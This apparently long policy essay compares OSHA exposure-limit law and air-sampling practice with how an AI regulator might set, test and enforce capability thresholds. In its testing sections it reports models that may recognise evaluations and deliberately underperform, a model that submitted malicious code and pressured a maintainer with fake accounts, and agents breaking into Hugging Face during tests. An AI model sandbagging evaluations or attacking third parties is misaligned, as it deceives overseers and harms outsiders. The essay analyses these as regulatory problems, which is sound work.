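The benzene decision left open whether OSHA must also weigh the costs of a limit against its benefits. The cotton industry argued that it must, after OSHA cut the limit for cotton dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis, at an estimated cost to industry of $656.5 million. A year after the benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to three in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). The majority relied on the dictionary definition of "feasible" as "capable of being done". It held that OSHA did not need to weigh costs against benefits because Congress had already done so when it wrote the Act, and had put workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it impossible.

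A third case settled how OSHA can show that a limit is feasible. Lead producers and users challenged a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the rule, and in 1981 the Supreme Court declined to review that decision. OSHA had to show that a typical firm could probably meet the limit in most of its operations, using equipment that was already in use or that engineers could develop before the deadline. OSHA notes that this reading even allows it to "require industry to meet PELs never attained anywhere". The agency also needed a reasonable estimate of the costs and grounds for thinking that the industry would survive them, though firms that had lagged behind their competitors on safety might close.

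The court could be generous to OSHA at this stage because a company that could not meet the limit could still raise that as a defence if OSHA cited it, and could give its workers respirators in the meantime. But proving feasibility one industry at a time is still slow. The court had sent OSHA back to look again at several industries, and a decade later it was still hearing challenges from six of them (D.C. Circuit, 1991).

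### Why a lawful limit can still permit harm

OSHA may tighten a limit only when workers face a significant risk, and only as far as is feasible. If the risk is still significant at the lowest feasible level, OSHA sets the limit there, and some workers will still fall ill. Residual risk is the harm expected among people exposed exactly at the limit.

| Substance and date of the rule | Limit (micrograms per cubic metre) | Expected harm per 1,000 workers exposed at the limit |
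|---|---|---|
| Cotton dust in yarn making, 1978 | 200 | About 130 with byssinosis, counting its mildest form |
| Hexavalent chromium, 2006 | 5 | More than 10 lung cancers |
| Crystalline silica, 2016 | 50 | 6 to 26 deaths from lung cancer, 43 from silicosis and 32 from kidney disease |

The union had asked for a cotton dust limit of 100 micrograms, but OSHA decided that the industry did not have the technology to reach it. OSHA set the highest limit, 750 micrograms, for weaving because ventilation controlled dust least well there, even though weavers were no less vulnerable to the dust than other workers.

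Silica is the fine dust that comes from cutting stone and concrete. The table's figures are from OSHA's 2013 proposal, and the final 2016 estimates were very similar. The National Law Review describes them as deaths the new limit would prevent, but that seems to be a mistake, because they match the risks OSHA estimated would remain at 50 micrograms. Together they come to between 80 and 100 deaths per 1,000 workers, though they come from separate studies and may overlap. Crowell & Moring's *OSHA Publishes Long-Anticipated Revision to Silica Standards* (2016) reports that OSHA called 50 micrograms "the lowest level feasible for all affected industries". It was still a large improvement on the old limits, which were equivalent to about 100 micrograms in general industry and 250 in construction. OSHA expected it to prevent 642 deaths a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Respirable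 Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* (2018).

Feasibility had shaped the silica limits long before the 1970 Act. The Congressional Research Service traces them to a 1929 government study of granite cutters in Vermont, which recommended a level that affordable ventilation could achieve. A review of that study noted that nobody had found that this level prevented silicosis. NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms in 1974, and OSHA adopted it 42 years later.

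A PEL therefore doesn't mark the boundary between safe and dangerous air. An AI threshold written under the same law would have the same defect. A developer that complied could truthfully say its model met the federal limit, and many people would take that to mean the model was safe.

### Significant risk before any catastrophe

Suppose Congress creates an AI safety agency under a statute that copies the wording of the 1970 Act but protects the public instead of employees. The agency issues a rule prohibiting companies from releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations unless it has certain safeguards, and the companies sue.

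The agency would probably begin with the attack on Hugging Face and the laboratory trials, which would show that some models can do harm, much as evidence from the Ohio factories showed that benzene could cause leukaemia. But the agency would also need evidence about models only just above its threshold. Findings about the most capable models would not support a rule that also covers much weaker ones, just as deaths at several hundred ppm did not support a limit of 1 ppm. If, as McCandlish said, a threshold of 10²⁶ left the attack outside regulation, the agency could cite it as actual harm from a smaller model. A capability threshold would be easier to defend in this respect because it is defined by the danger. The parties would then argue in court about whether a particular model had crossed it.

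OSHA's benchmark does not suit rare disasters. It concerns the risk to one worker, and chemical risks are concentrated on a fairly small number of workers. An AI disaster could strike anyone. If AI-assisted attacks killed 50 Americans every year for 45 years, 2,250 people would die out of about 340 million. That is a risk of 6.6 in a million for each person, about 150 times below the benchmark, yet no government would call it insignificant. For an attack that killed a million Americans, the annual probability p at which each person's risk reached one in 1,000 over 45 years would satisfy

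45 × p × (1 million / 340 million) = 1/1,000,

which gives p ≈ 0.76 percent, or about one such attack every 130 years. An agency that used OSHA's benchmark would have to tolerate anything rarer. A statute for AI would need a benchmark for the whole of society, like the British one for accidents that kill 50 or more people.

The words "more likely than not" cause a further problem. Suppose the agency's experts think there is a 60 percent chance that the annual probability of such an attack is 0.1 percent, and a 40 percent chance that it is 3 percent. The average is 1.26 percent, well above the 0.76 percent benchmark, but the true figure is more likely than not to be 0.1 percent, well below it. On one reading of the benzene opinion, the agency would lose even though its best overall estimate exceeds the benchmark. The agency could reply that uncertainty about a risk is part of the risk. That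 seems the better view for irreversible disasters, but a court might not accept it unless it was written into the statute.

In other ways, the benzene decision gives regulators more room than its reputation suggests. Stevens required neither scientific certainty nor an exact probability, and he allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Justice Lewis Powell, who cast the fifth vote, accepted that OSHA could rely on the weight of expert opinion where no method could produce a reasonable number. The four dissenters would have allowed at least as much, so a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court did not insist on a number. OSHA has produced numbers anyway, as the safer course. When an appeals court rejected its mass update in 1992, the court faulted OSHA for not quantifying the risk from individual substances.

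An agency could also begin with less demanding requirements. Stevens wrote that if OSHA set a limit of 5 ppm for benzene, it could still require air monitoring and medical tests at lower concentrations to check whether the limit was too high. An AI agency could similarly defend a low compute threshold that triggered only testing and reporting, as a way to find out which models are dangerous. The same threshold would be much harder to defend if it blocked a release.

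The agency must also show that its rule would reduce the risk. OSHA can usually show this because lowering the concentration in a factory lowers the dose for everyone who works there. But if an equally capable AI model were already available to download, safeguards on new American models would do little to stop a determined attacker. A court could then accept that the danger was real and still reject the rule as a poor remedy.

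### Feasibility when no safeguard is good enough

If the developer of a very capable model could prevent most misuse but not all of it, a regulator following OSHA's approach would require the best available safeguards and allow the release. OSHA did roughly this with silica. But the remaining risk from the model might be a small chance of a pandemic, and many of the people exposed to that risk would never have used the model.

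The decision on OSHA's lead standard lets a regulator demand technology that doesn't yet exist, but the regulator must show that companies making a serious effort could probably develop it in time. This power is therefore weakest for the hardest safety problems. OSHA could point to ventilation systems that needed refinement. An AI agency could make a similar case for better protection against model theft. It would struggle to make one for a method of guaranteeing that a highly capable agent never evades control, because nobody knows whether or when such a method will exist.

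The agency could answer that any company can delay a model or not release it. The dispute would then be about economic feasibility. A rule that held back one model until its safeguards improved would not obviously threaten an industry that could keep selling its older ones, but a permanent ban on all models above a certain ability might. The courts' distinction between the survival of an industry and that of a firm would also be hard to apply. Closing one battery factory among hundreds changes the industry little, but if only a few companies can train leading models, the failure of one would immediately change the industry's competitive structure.

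Congress doesn't have to copy the feasibility test. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must set its primary national air quality standards without considering cost, and the Supreme Court confirmed this in 2001. An AI statute could require safeguards "to the extent feasible" for most dangers. For a few extreme dangers, it could forbid release until the developer shows that the remaining risk is below a stated level, which would move the burden of proof from the agency to the developer.

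### Who has to prove what

Congress has shifted the burden of proof to manufacturers before. In a footnote to the benzene opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that federal pesticide law requires manufacturers to establish that their products continue to be safe. The burden matters most when the evidence is poor, because the side that bears it loses if neither side can prove its case.

| System | Who must show what | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
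|---|---|---|
| PEL | OSHA must show a significant risk at the existing limit and a feasible way to reduce it | The old limit stays |
| REACH registration | The company must supply safety data, but the authorities must show an unacceptable risk before they restrict the substance | Sales normally continue once the company has supplied the data |
| EU AI Act above 10²⁵ operations | The developer must show that its model does not pose a systemic risk | The developer's extra duties apply |
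| Approval of new drugs | The company must show that the drug is safe and effective | The company cannot sell it |

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, divides the burden of proof between companies and the authorities. Companies must supply data on their chemicals, which gives the authorities a starting point that OSHA often lacks. The European Chemicals Agency checks every file for completeness but examines only some in depth, so registering a chemical does not mean it has been approved. Companies need permission to use certain substances of very high concern. For AI, the duty to supply data would be useful on its own, because developers hold most of the evidence about what their models can do. An agency with OSHA's burden of proof and no right to that evidence would rarely win in court.

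The EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can try to rebut, works because a mistake does fairly little harm and the developer can still sell the model. The same presumption would be much harder to justify if it kept the model off the market.

Drug regulators do keep products off the market. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, examines whether this approach would suit AI. Carpenter is a political scientist who wrote a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He and Ezell doubted that the approach would suit AI in any simple form. A drug is a well-defined product, but it is unclear whether an AI regulator would be approving a model, a version of it or the system built around it. Drug trials estimate how often a drug causes harm, but the probabilities of harm from AI may be unknowable. Harm from AI can also spread far beyond the user,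 and several companies may share responsibility for it. Carpenter and Ezell thought regulators could overcome some of these difficulties by experimenting and improving their tests.

Their point about probabilities poses the most serious problem for the burden of proof. No trial could show that a model's chance of enabling a successful biological attack was below one in a million, so a law that required such proof would in effect be a ban. If the agency accepted weaker evidence to avoid a ban, approval might mean little more than that the company had filled in the forms. Approval at release would also come too late to address dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally.

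### How heavy the regulator's burden should be

Stevens's main argument for putting the burden on OSHA was that the agency's policy had no natural limit. Thousands of workplace substances were known or suspected carcinogens. If suspicion were enough, OSHA could impose enormous costs on almost any industry for benefits too small to measure. Powell added that a regulator that ignores costs may make workers less safe overall, because money spent on a trivial hazard isn't available for a grave one. The burden also led OSHA to estimate risks carefully, and its silica rule survived challenges from both industry and unions in 2017.

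These arguments apply to AI with some force. Almost any capable model could conceivably contribute to a disaster, so a rule based on possibility alone would cover almost all of them. The largest companies could afford to comply and might welcome a rule that their smaller rivals could not afford to follow. An agency that has to prove its case must also publish its reasons. Without that obligation, a government can block releases on unspecified criteria, as the Trump administration has reportedly done.

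Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in his dissent that the decision placed "the burden of medical uncertainty squarely on the shoulders of the American worker", the person the Act was supposed to protect. Leukaemia can appear more than 20 years after exposure, and few employers had kept records of what their workers breathed. Direct evidence about levels between 1 and 10 ppm would not exist for the foreseeable future, so waiting for it before setting a limit would leave people exposed. OSHA says the analysis it now carries out uses so many resources that it has difficulty prioritising the worst hazards.

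Delay is a bigger problem in regulating AI than in regulating benzene. The nine years between OSHA's two benzene rules did workers serious harm, but the second rule still covered the same chemical. An AI agency that took nine years to prove its case would be regulating models that nobody used any more.

The best compromise is probably to require stronger evidence for more intrusive rules. An agency should need only a plausible danger to require testing and the disclosure of results, but a well-supported finding of significant risk to require costly safeguards. It should need strong evidence to stop a release, unless the danger looks grave and the developer has the missing evidence. In that case, the agency should be able to impose a short delay while the developer tries to rebut the finding. The 1970 Act similarly provides for an emergency standard that takes effect at once if workers face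 "grave danger", after which OSHA has six months to issue a permanent rule. Courts may still block such a measure before it takes effect, as they did with the emergency rule for benzene.

### Recent rulings on agency power

A second argument in the benzene case matters more now than it did in 1980. Justice William Rehnquist voted against OSHA because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally delegated its own responsibility to the agency. In his view, Congress had told OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible" without deciding how to weigh safety against cost. Stevens's opinion avoided the constitutional question partly by reading the significant-risk test into the Act.

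The Supreme Court has since become more suspicious of broad agency powers. In January 2022 it blocked an OSHA emergency rule that required large employers to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. The majority held that the 1970 Act covers workplace dangers, not public health in general, and that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for a measure this significant. Later that year the Court applied similar reasoning to the EPA's climate rules. In 2024 it ended the forty-year-old practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

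An existing agency would be unwise to base an AI threshold on a law that Congress wrote for something else. OSHA could perhaps regulate AI that injures workers, but not a model's ability to help people make weapons. A new agency with vague instructions would also be vulnerable in court, because judges would decide for themselves what "significant" or "feasible" meant for AI.

But none of these rulings prevents Congress from clearly giving an agency strong powers. In 2025 the Court rejected a claim that Congress had delegated too much to the Federal Communications Commission, because the statute gave the agency adequate guidance. Under the 2024 decision, a statute may still expressly let an agency define a term, within limits, and courts review an agency's findings of fact as they did before. An AI statute has the best chance in court if it specifies which catastrophes it covers, how much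 risk is too much, whether expert judgement can support a finding and who must prove what. Congress left most of those questions open in 1970, and a divided Court answered them for benzene ten years later.

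## Testing whether the limit is exceeded

Even an exposure limit that courts have upheld protects workers only if someone checks whether workplaces exceed it. OSHA inspectors collect an air sample with a pump, get a laboratory result, and compare it with the limit using a short calculation that allows for error. People who test AI models follow similar steps, but they have no standard instrument, and a model may behave differently during a test.

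### How an inspector reaches a verdict

Under OSHA's technical manual, inspectors sample the workers who are likely to have the highest exposure. In a frozen-food plant that uses dry ice, they would choose the people who stand nearest to it for longest, and ignore someone who only passes through. They sample at least the whole shift less one hour, and they check that the employer has not cut production for the day. They then work out the time-weighted average, E = (C₁T₁ + C₂T₂ + … + CₙTₙ) / 8. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) gives the example of a substance with a limit of 100 ppm. A worker breathes 150 ppm for two hours, 75 ppm for two hours and 50 ppm for four:

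(2 × 150 + 2 × 75 + 4 × 50) / 8 = 81.25 ppm.

The exposure is legal.

Pumps drift and laboratory analyses vary, so OSHA's laboratory reports a sampling and analytical error with each result. The inspector divides the average by the limit, then adds the error to get an upper bound and subtracts it to get a lower one, each with 95 percent confidence. If the error is 0.10, three readings against a limit of 100 ppm lead to three different verdicts:

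| Measured average | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81.25 ppm | 0.71 | 0.91 | No violation |
| 106 ppm | 0.96 | 1.16 | Possible overexposure |
| 115 ppm | 1.05 | 1.25 | Violation |

An inspector needs a lower bound above 1 to establish a violation. At 106 ppm, the inspector can sample again, or tell the employer and the workers' representative that people may be overexposed but the data don't prove it. Other rules favour the employer too. Time without a sample counts as zero exposure, so a worker who breathes 110 ppm all day but wears the pump for only seven hours has an official average of 96 ppm. If the pump's flow rate differs before and after the shift, the manual recommends the higher rate, which gives a lower concentration. OSHA looks for the worst exposures and then gives the employer the benefit of the doubt. This makes citations easier to defend, but it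 also means that some employers who overexpose workers are not cited.

For chemicals that harm the same organ, the inspector applies the mixture formula, in which the sum of Cᵢ/Lᵢ must not exceed 1. The inspector must also combine the measurement errors. The print worker's toluene and xylene added up to 1.1. If each measurement had an independent error of 10 percent, the errors would partly cancel, so the pooled error would be about 7 percent and the violation would be clear. With errors of 15 percent, the pooled error would be nearly 11 percent, and the inspector could not be sure of a violation.

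### The same steps for a model

AI testing has no equivalent manual, but the stages would be much the same.

| Step | Air sample | Model test |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | The workers and tasks with the highest likely exposure | Tasks close to the feared harm, such as breaking into a practice network |
| Bring out the worst case | A normal day at full production | Elicitation with good prompts, tools, further training and ample computing time |
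| Score | Shift average divided by the limit | Share of attempts that succeed, or experts' marks |
| Allow a margin | Sampling and analytical error | Chance variation, plus an allowance for abilities the testers failed to draw out |
| Decide | Violation, possible overexposure or no violation | Above, possibly above or below the threshold |
| Retest | When the process or ventilation changes | After further training, new tools or a large fall in computing prices |

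Suppose a threshold covers any model that completes a specified attack on at least 20 percent of attempts, and a model succeeds on 7 of 50, or 14 percent. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on its true success rate is about 25 percent, so the model is classified as "possibly above" the threshold. If it succeeded at the same rate over 400 attempts, the upper bound would fall to about 17 percent, and the model would be classified as below the threshold.

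An OSHA inspector who is unsure whether exposure exceeded the limit doesn't issue a citation. That is reasonable when the result may be a fine, but it is the wrong default for a threshold that triggers precautions. A developer should have to take the precautions unless the upper bound of the capability estimate is below the threshold. It would then have a reason to pay for more test attempts, whereas under OSHA's rule it could benefit from testing too little to prove that the threshold was exceeded.

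### How far elicitation moves the result

Chance variation is usually the smaller part of the error. Access to tools alone can change a score considerably. In July 2025, xAI reported that its Grok 4 model correctly answered about 25 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, without tools and about 39 percent with them. A version that ran several copies in parallel reached 44 percent.

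The computing budget matters at least as much for cyberattacks. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Folkerts and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested seven models on two simulated networks, one of which took 32 steps to attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent and required no extra skill from the person running the model. Each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. If a model averaged ten steps at 10 million tokens and gained the full 59 percent, it would average about 16 steps at 100 million and, if the trend continued, about 22 at a billion. A developer that stopped testing at 10 million tokens would then report less than half the steps that an attacker with a billion tokens might complete.

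Further training can also change a score, and it accounts for most of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 on Anthropic's capability index. Someone who obtains a model's weights can train it further, so a test of the released version may not show what their version can do.

A poor score therefore shows only that one team, with its tools and budget, did not get the model to succeed. OSHA's laboratory can estimate its error by measuring known amounts of a chemical, but nobody has a model of known ability to calibrate a test against. The best substitute is probably to plot success against budget, as Folkerts and colleagues did, and read off the result at the largest budget a plausible attacker would have. The EU's Code of Practice similarly calls for developers to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as realistic misusers could.

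Tests can also become too easy. A charcoal sampling tube has a second layer to catch any chemical that gets through when the first is full. If the laboratory finds more than a quarter of the total in the second layer, it warns that the reading may be too low. When the best models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores may likewise understate their abilities. The only remedy is a harder test, which takes time to write and breaks the series of results that evaluators used to see how quickly models were improving.

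### When a model recognises the test

Employers can also behave differently during an inspection. They can slow the production line, open the doors or send the most exposed worker home. Federal law makes it a crime to give unauthorised advance notice of an inspection, and inspectors ask workers whether the day is typical. They also look for signs of tampering with the sampling pump. These precautions work because, once normal production is running, benzene evaporates at its usual rate whether or not anyone is measuring it.

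A model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. According to a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart. This doesn't prove that they change their behaviour when they do. But a model could seem safer than it is if it recognised a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately did badly, or recognised a test of its conduct and behaved better than usual.

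Repeating the test would reduce chance error but would not correct the result, because a model that deliberately underperforms may do so every time. Evaluators can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes the test, make tests more realistic, and compare the results with the model's behavior in ordinary use. That comparison is less useful for assessing dangerous abilities than for assessing behavior, since ordinary users seldom try to build weapons.

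### When the test causes the harm

Air sampling is almost harmless. The main risk to people nearby that the technical manual mentions is that an inspector may drop broken glass from a sampling tube in a food factory. Testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour, however, can produce that behaviour.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute described the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and has found no evidence of real-world harm. OpenAI's agents were also in a test when they broke into Hugging Face, an outside company, that month, and that attack damaged the company's security.

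These incidents show that realism and safety conflict in testing. A model cut off from the internet can't attack a stranger, but the artificial setting may make the test easier to recognise and will leave out some of what a real attacker could use. When the institute later replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much less they would attack outside a test.

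A testing rule for AI therefore needs safety requirements for the tests, much as laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have containment rules. Evaluators could start in an isolated copy of the network and open outside connections one at a time, with a person or a separate system able to stop the test. Without such requirements, a law that made every large developer test for dangerous abilities would create more chances for something to escape.

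### Whether combined abilities need a mixture rule

OSHA's mixture formula is a poor fit for a model with several moderate abilities, because it applies only to effects that add together. A closer parallel in the technical manual is potentiation, in which a chemical that does not harm an organ makes another chemical much more harmful to it. Isopropanol does not damage the liver on its own, but it greatly increases the damage that carbon tetrachloride does. Similarly, the ability to work unsupervised for days may be harmless in a model that cannot hack but very dangerous in one that can.

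Adding scores could also make a rule too strict. If an attack has three stages and a model has a 60 percent chance of completing each, its chance of completing all three is 0.6³, or about 22 percent. If its chance at each stage rises to 90 percent, its chance of completing all three rises to 73 percent. A model that scores 90 percent on two stages and zero on the third cannot complete the attack alone, even if its total score is high.

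The simplest solution is to test the whole task, as Folkerts and colleagues did with their 32-step attack, so that no formula is needed to combine the parts. A mixture rule could still help to decide when to run such a test, because a full simulation takes far more work than a set of questions. For example, a developer might have to run one whenever two related abilities both passed half of their thresholds. The choice of half would be arbitrary, but a poor choice would lead to an unnecessary or late test, and the test would still determine whether the model was dangerous.

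### Who does the measuring

Employers take most workplace air samples. The comprehensive standards require them to monitor the air, and many do so voluntarily for other chemicals. OSHA (1985) explained in a letter that its inspectors check whether an employer's data are reliable and pay attention to production levels and working practices. Inspectors can then take their own samples, and can seek a warrant if an employer refuses entry. Workers and their representatives have a legal right to see exposure records, which employers must generally keep for at least 30 years.

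AI developers also do most of the testing of their own models, but outsiders have less power to check it. The UK institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies, and Ansari points out that this arrangement depends on the companies continuing to volunteer. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

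Checking compute should be easier, because using chips leaves records. Ansari reports that cloud companies already keep data on chip use and power for billing, and that software using such data has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software against a customer who is trying to disguise the work. Nvidia's H100 chips also contain counters that record operations, but they were built for debugging and can be tampered with. A secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to become common enough to be useful.

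*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader checks by private auditors with access to confidential information, with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI companies, including METR, so they have an interest in the proposal. The paper does propose checks on auditors, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods between working for an auditor and for a developer, and a body to oversee the auditors.

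Brundage and colleagues also warn that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those no longer hold. This would suit capability thresholds well, because a fixed one-year certificate could outlast the version of the model that the auditors tested.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

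METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how much difference access makes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the overall risk.

METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before its release in September. It ran a few tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. This resembles an OSHA inspector reviewing the employer's own sampling results and taking a few more samples to compare. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

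The next assessment was much more extensive. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

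| Way of estimating the speed-up since October 2025 | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index, main estimate | 1.9 |
| The same estimate, 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

An OSHA inspector follows a prescribed method, so would not face most of these choices. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up, but considered that figure very uncertain.

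According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that these included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

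Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. It gave the same reason on 4 December, when it refused to give the unredacted report to a committee of the UK House of Commons. In a letter to the committee's chair, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". The concern is legitimate, since publishing a faster way to train AI could increase the danger that the assessment was meant to measure. But it doesn't explain why a government inspector with a duty of secrecy could not see the evidence.

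The private material matters because Anthropic's public statement left out most of the doubt about its estimate. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two, though Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. An inspector with a reading of 1.97 against a limit of 2 would call it possible overexposure unless the measurement was accurate to within 1.5 percent.

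METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders who had seen only the published report would have had little basis for that judgement, which is a strong argument for giving evaluators access to more than the published report.

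The arrangement still depended on the company's consent. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. Since September, it has offered its own public measure of compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but METR did not verify the division. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. METR also disclosed that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. An OSHA inspector does not face this risk, because the employer does not decide whether the inspector may return.

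Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to its own risk assessors'. This would make it less dependent on one group's judgement. But evaluators would be in a much stronger position if a law guaranteed their access and let them give the full evidence to a regulator.

### Inspections and penalties

Federal OSHA carried out more than 34,000 inspections in the 2024 fiscal year, most of them about safety hazards such as falls. At that rate, it would need more than a century to visit every workplace it covers. There are so few leading AI developers that a regulator could keep staff at each one all year. An AI regulator would be limited more by a lack of expertise and legal access than by the number of sites.

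| Law | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA, serious violation | $16,550 | OSHA |
| OSHA, wilful or repeated violation | $165,514 | OSHA |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |

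The OSHA figures took effect in January 2025. They apply to each violation, so a factory with many violations can owe much more, but the penalty for an overexposure the employer did not know about may be less than the cost of better ventilation. California's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Only the EU's penalty rises with the company's turnover, and a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million.

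Enforcement of the AI laws has barely begun. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, calling the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Developers break these AI laws by failing to test, report or take required precautions, not simply by having a model that scores above a threshold. SB 53 also penalises a large developer that departs from its own published framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer in California might therefore comply by promising only modest tests, running them and truthfully reporting that it found nothing, even if a better-funded tester would have found a dangerous ability. To close that gap, the law would have to set a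 minimum standard for eliciting abilities, much as OSHA requires a full-shift sample from the workers closest to the source.

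## Covering the harm that lawful exposure still causes

Even perfect testing would leave some workers unprotected, because many exposures that harm people are legal. OSHA itself describes many of the permissible exposure limits (PELs) it enforces as "outdated and inadequate". Its newer limits also leave some risk, because it can tighten a limit only as far as industry can manage. Employers, states and OSHA have several ways to protect workers whose exposure is below the limit. Most of these methods have a counterpart in AI, where company safety frameworks often go further than the law.

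### How far the limits differ

The figures below come from OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits* tables, which list other bodies' limits beside the federal ones, and from OSHA's pages on *Toluene*, *Styrene*, *Hexane* and *Hydrogen Sulfide*. The TLV for carbon disulfide comes from Haz-Map's *Carbon disulfide*. All figures are in parts per million, averaged over a shift unless marked as a ceiling.

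| Substance | Federal PEL | California's limit | NIOSH REL | ACGIH TLV (year) | PEL divided by the lowest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toluene | 200 | 10 | 100 | 20 (2006) | 20 |
| Styrene | 100 | 50 | 50 | 10 (2020) | 10 |
| n-Hexane | 500 | 50 | 50 | 50 (1996) | 10 |
| Carbon disulfide | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Hydrogen sulfide | 20 (ceiling) | 10 | 10 (ceiling) | 1 (2009) | 20 |

The limits differ partly because the bodies wanted to prevent different harms. NIOSH chose 100 ppm for toluene in 1973 to prevent confusion, slow reactions and poor coordination. ACGIH chose 20 ppm in 2006 to prevent miscarriages and changes in colour vision too slight for a worker to notice. California lowered its enforceable limit to 10 ppm in 2012, so enforceable limits can be stricter than voluntary ones.

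For the solvent n-hexane, the other three bodies agree on a limit of 50 ppm. People metabolize n-hexane into a compound that damages the nerves, according to NIOSH's archive of OSHA's 1989 rulemaking. OSHA cut its limit from 500 ppm to 50 that year, but the limit went back to 500 when a court struck down the whole rule.

The hydrogen sulfide figures are harder to compare, because a ceiling and a shift average measure different things. Breathing a steady 15 ppm is within the federal ceiling for factory workers but over the federal limit for construction workers, which is an average of 10 ppm. The widest gap in OSHA's tables may be for ethylene dibromide, a suspected carcinogen. Its PEL is 20 ppm, more than 400 times the 0.045 ppm that NIOSH recommends.

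States can close some of these gaps. Oregon OSHA (2021) prioritized manganese because so many of the state's workers were exposed to it, and set an average limit of 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre. The federal rule has no average limit, only a ceiling of 5 milligrams per cubic metre. Manganese was among the seven substances that federal OSHA studied in the 1990s and then took no action on.

### Protecting people below the limit

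An action level, the concentration at which an employer must begin regular monitoring, allows for variation from day to day. A sample covers one shift, and exposure on the next may be higher. Suppose a worker's typical exposure is half the PEL, and on about two days in three it is within a factor of 1.5 of that. With the skewed distribution that hygienists usually find, the worker will be over the PEL on about 4 percent of days, or about 16 percent if the spread is a factor of two. Half the PEL is therefore a sensible place to start monitoring, but an employer can't assume that all exposures below it are safe.

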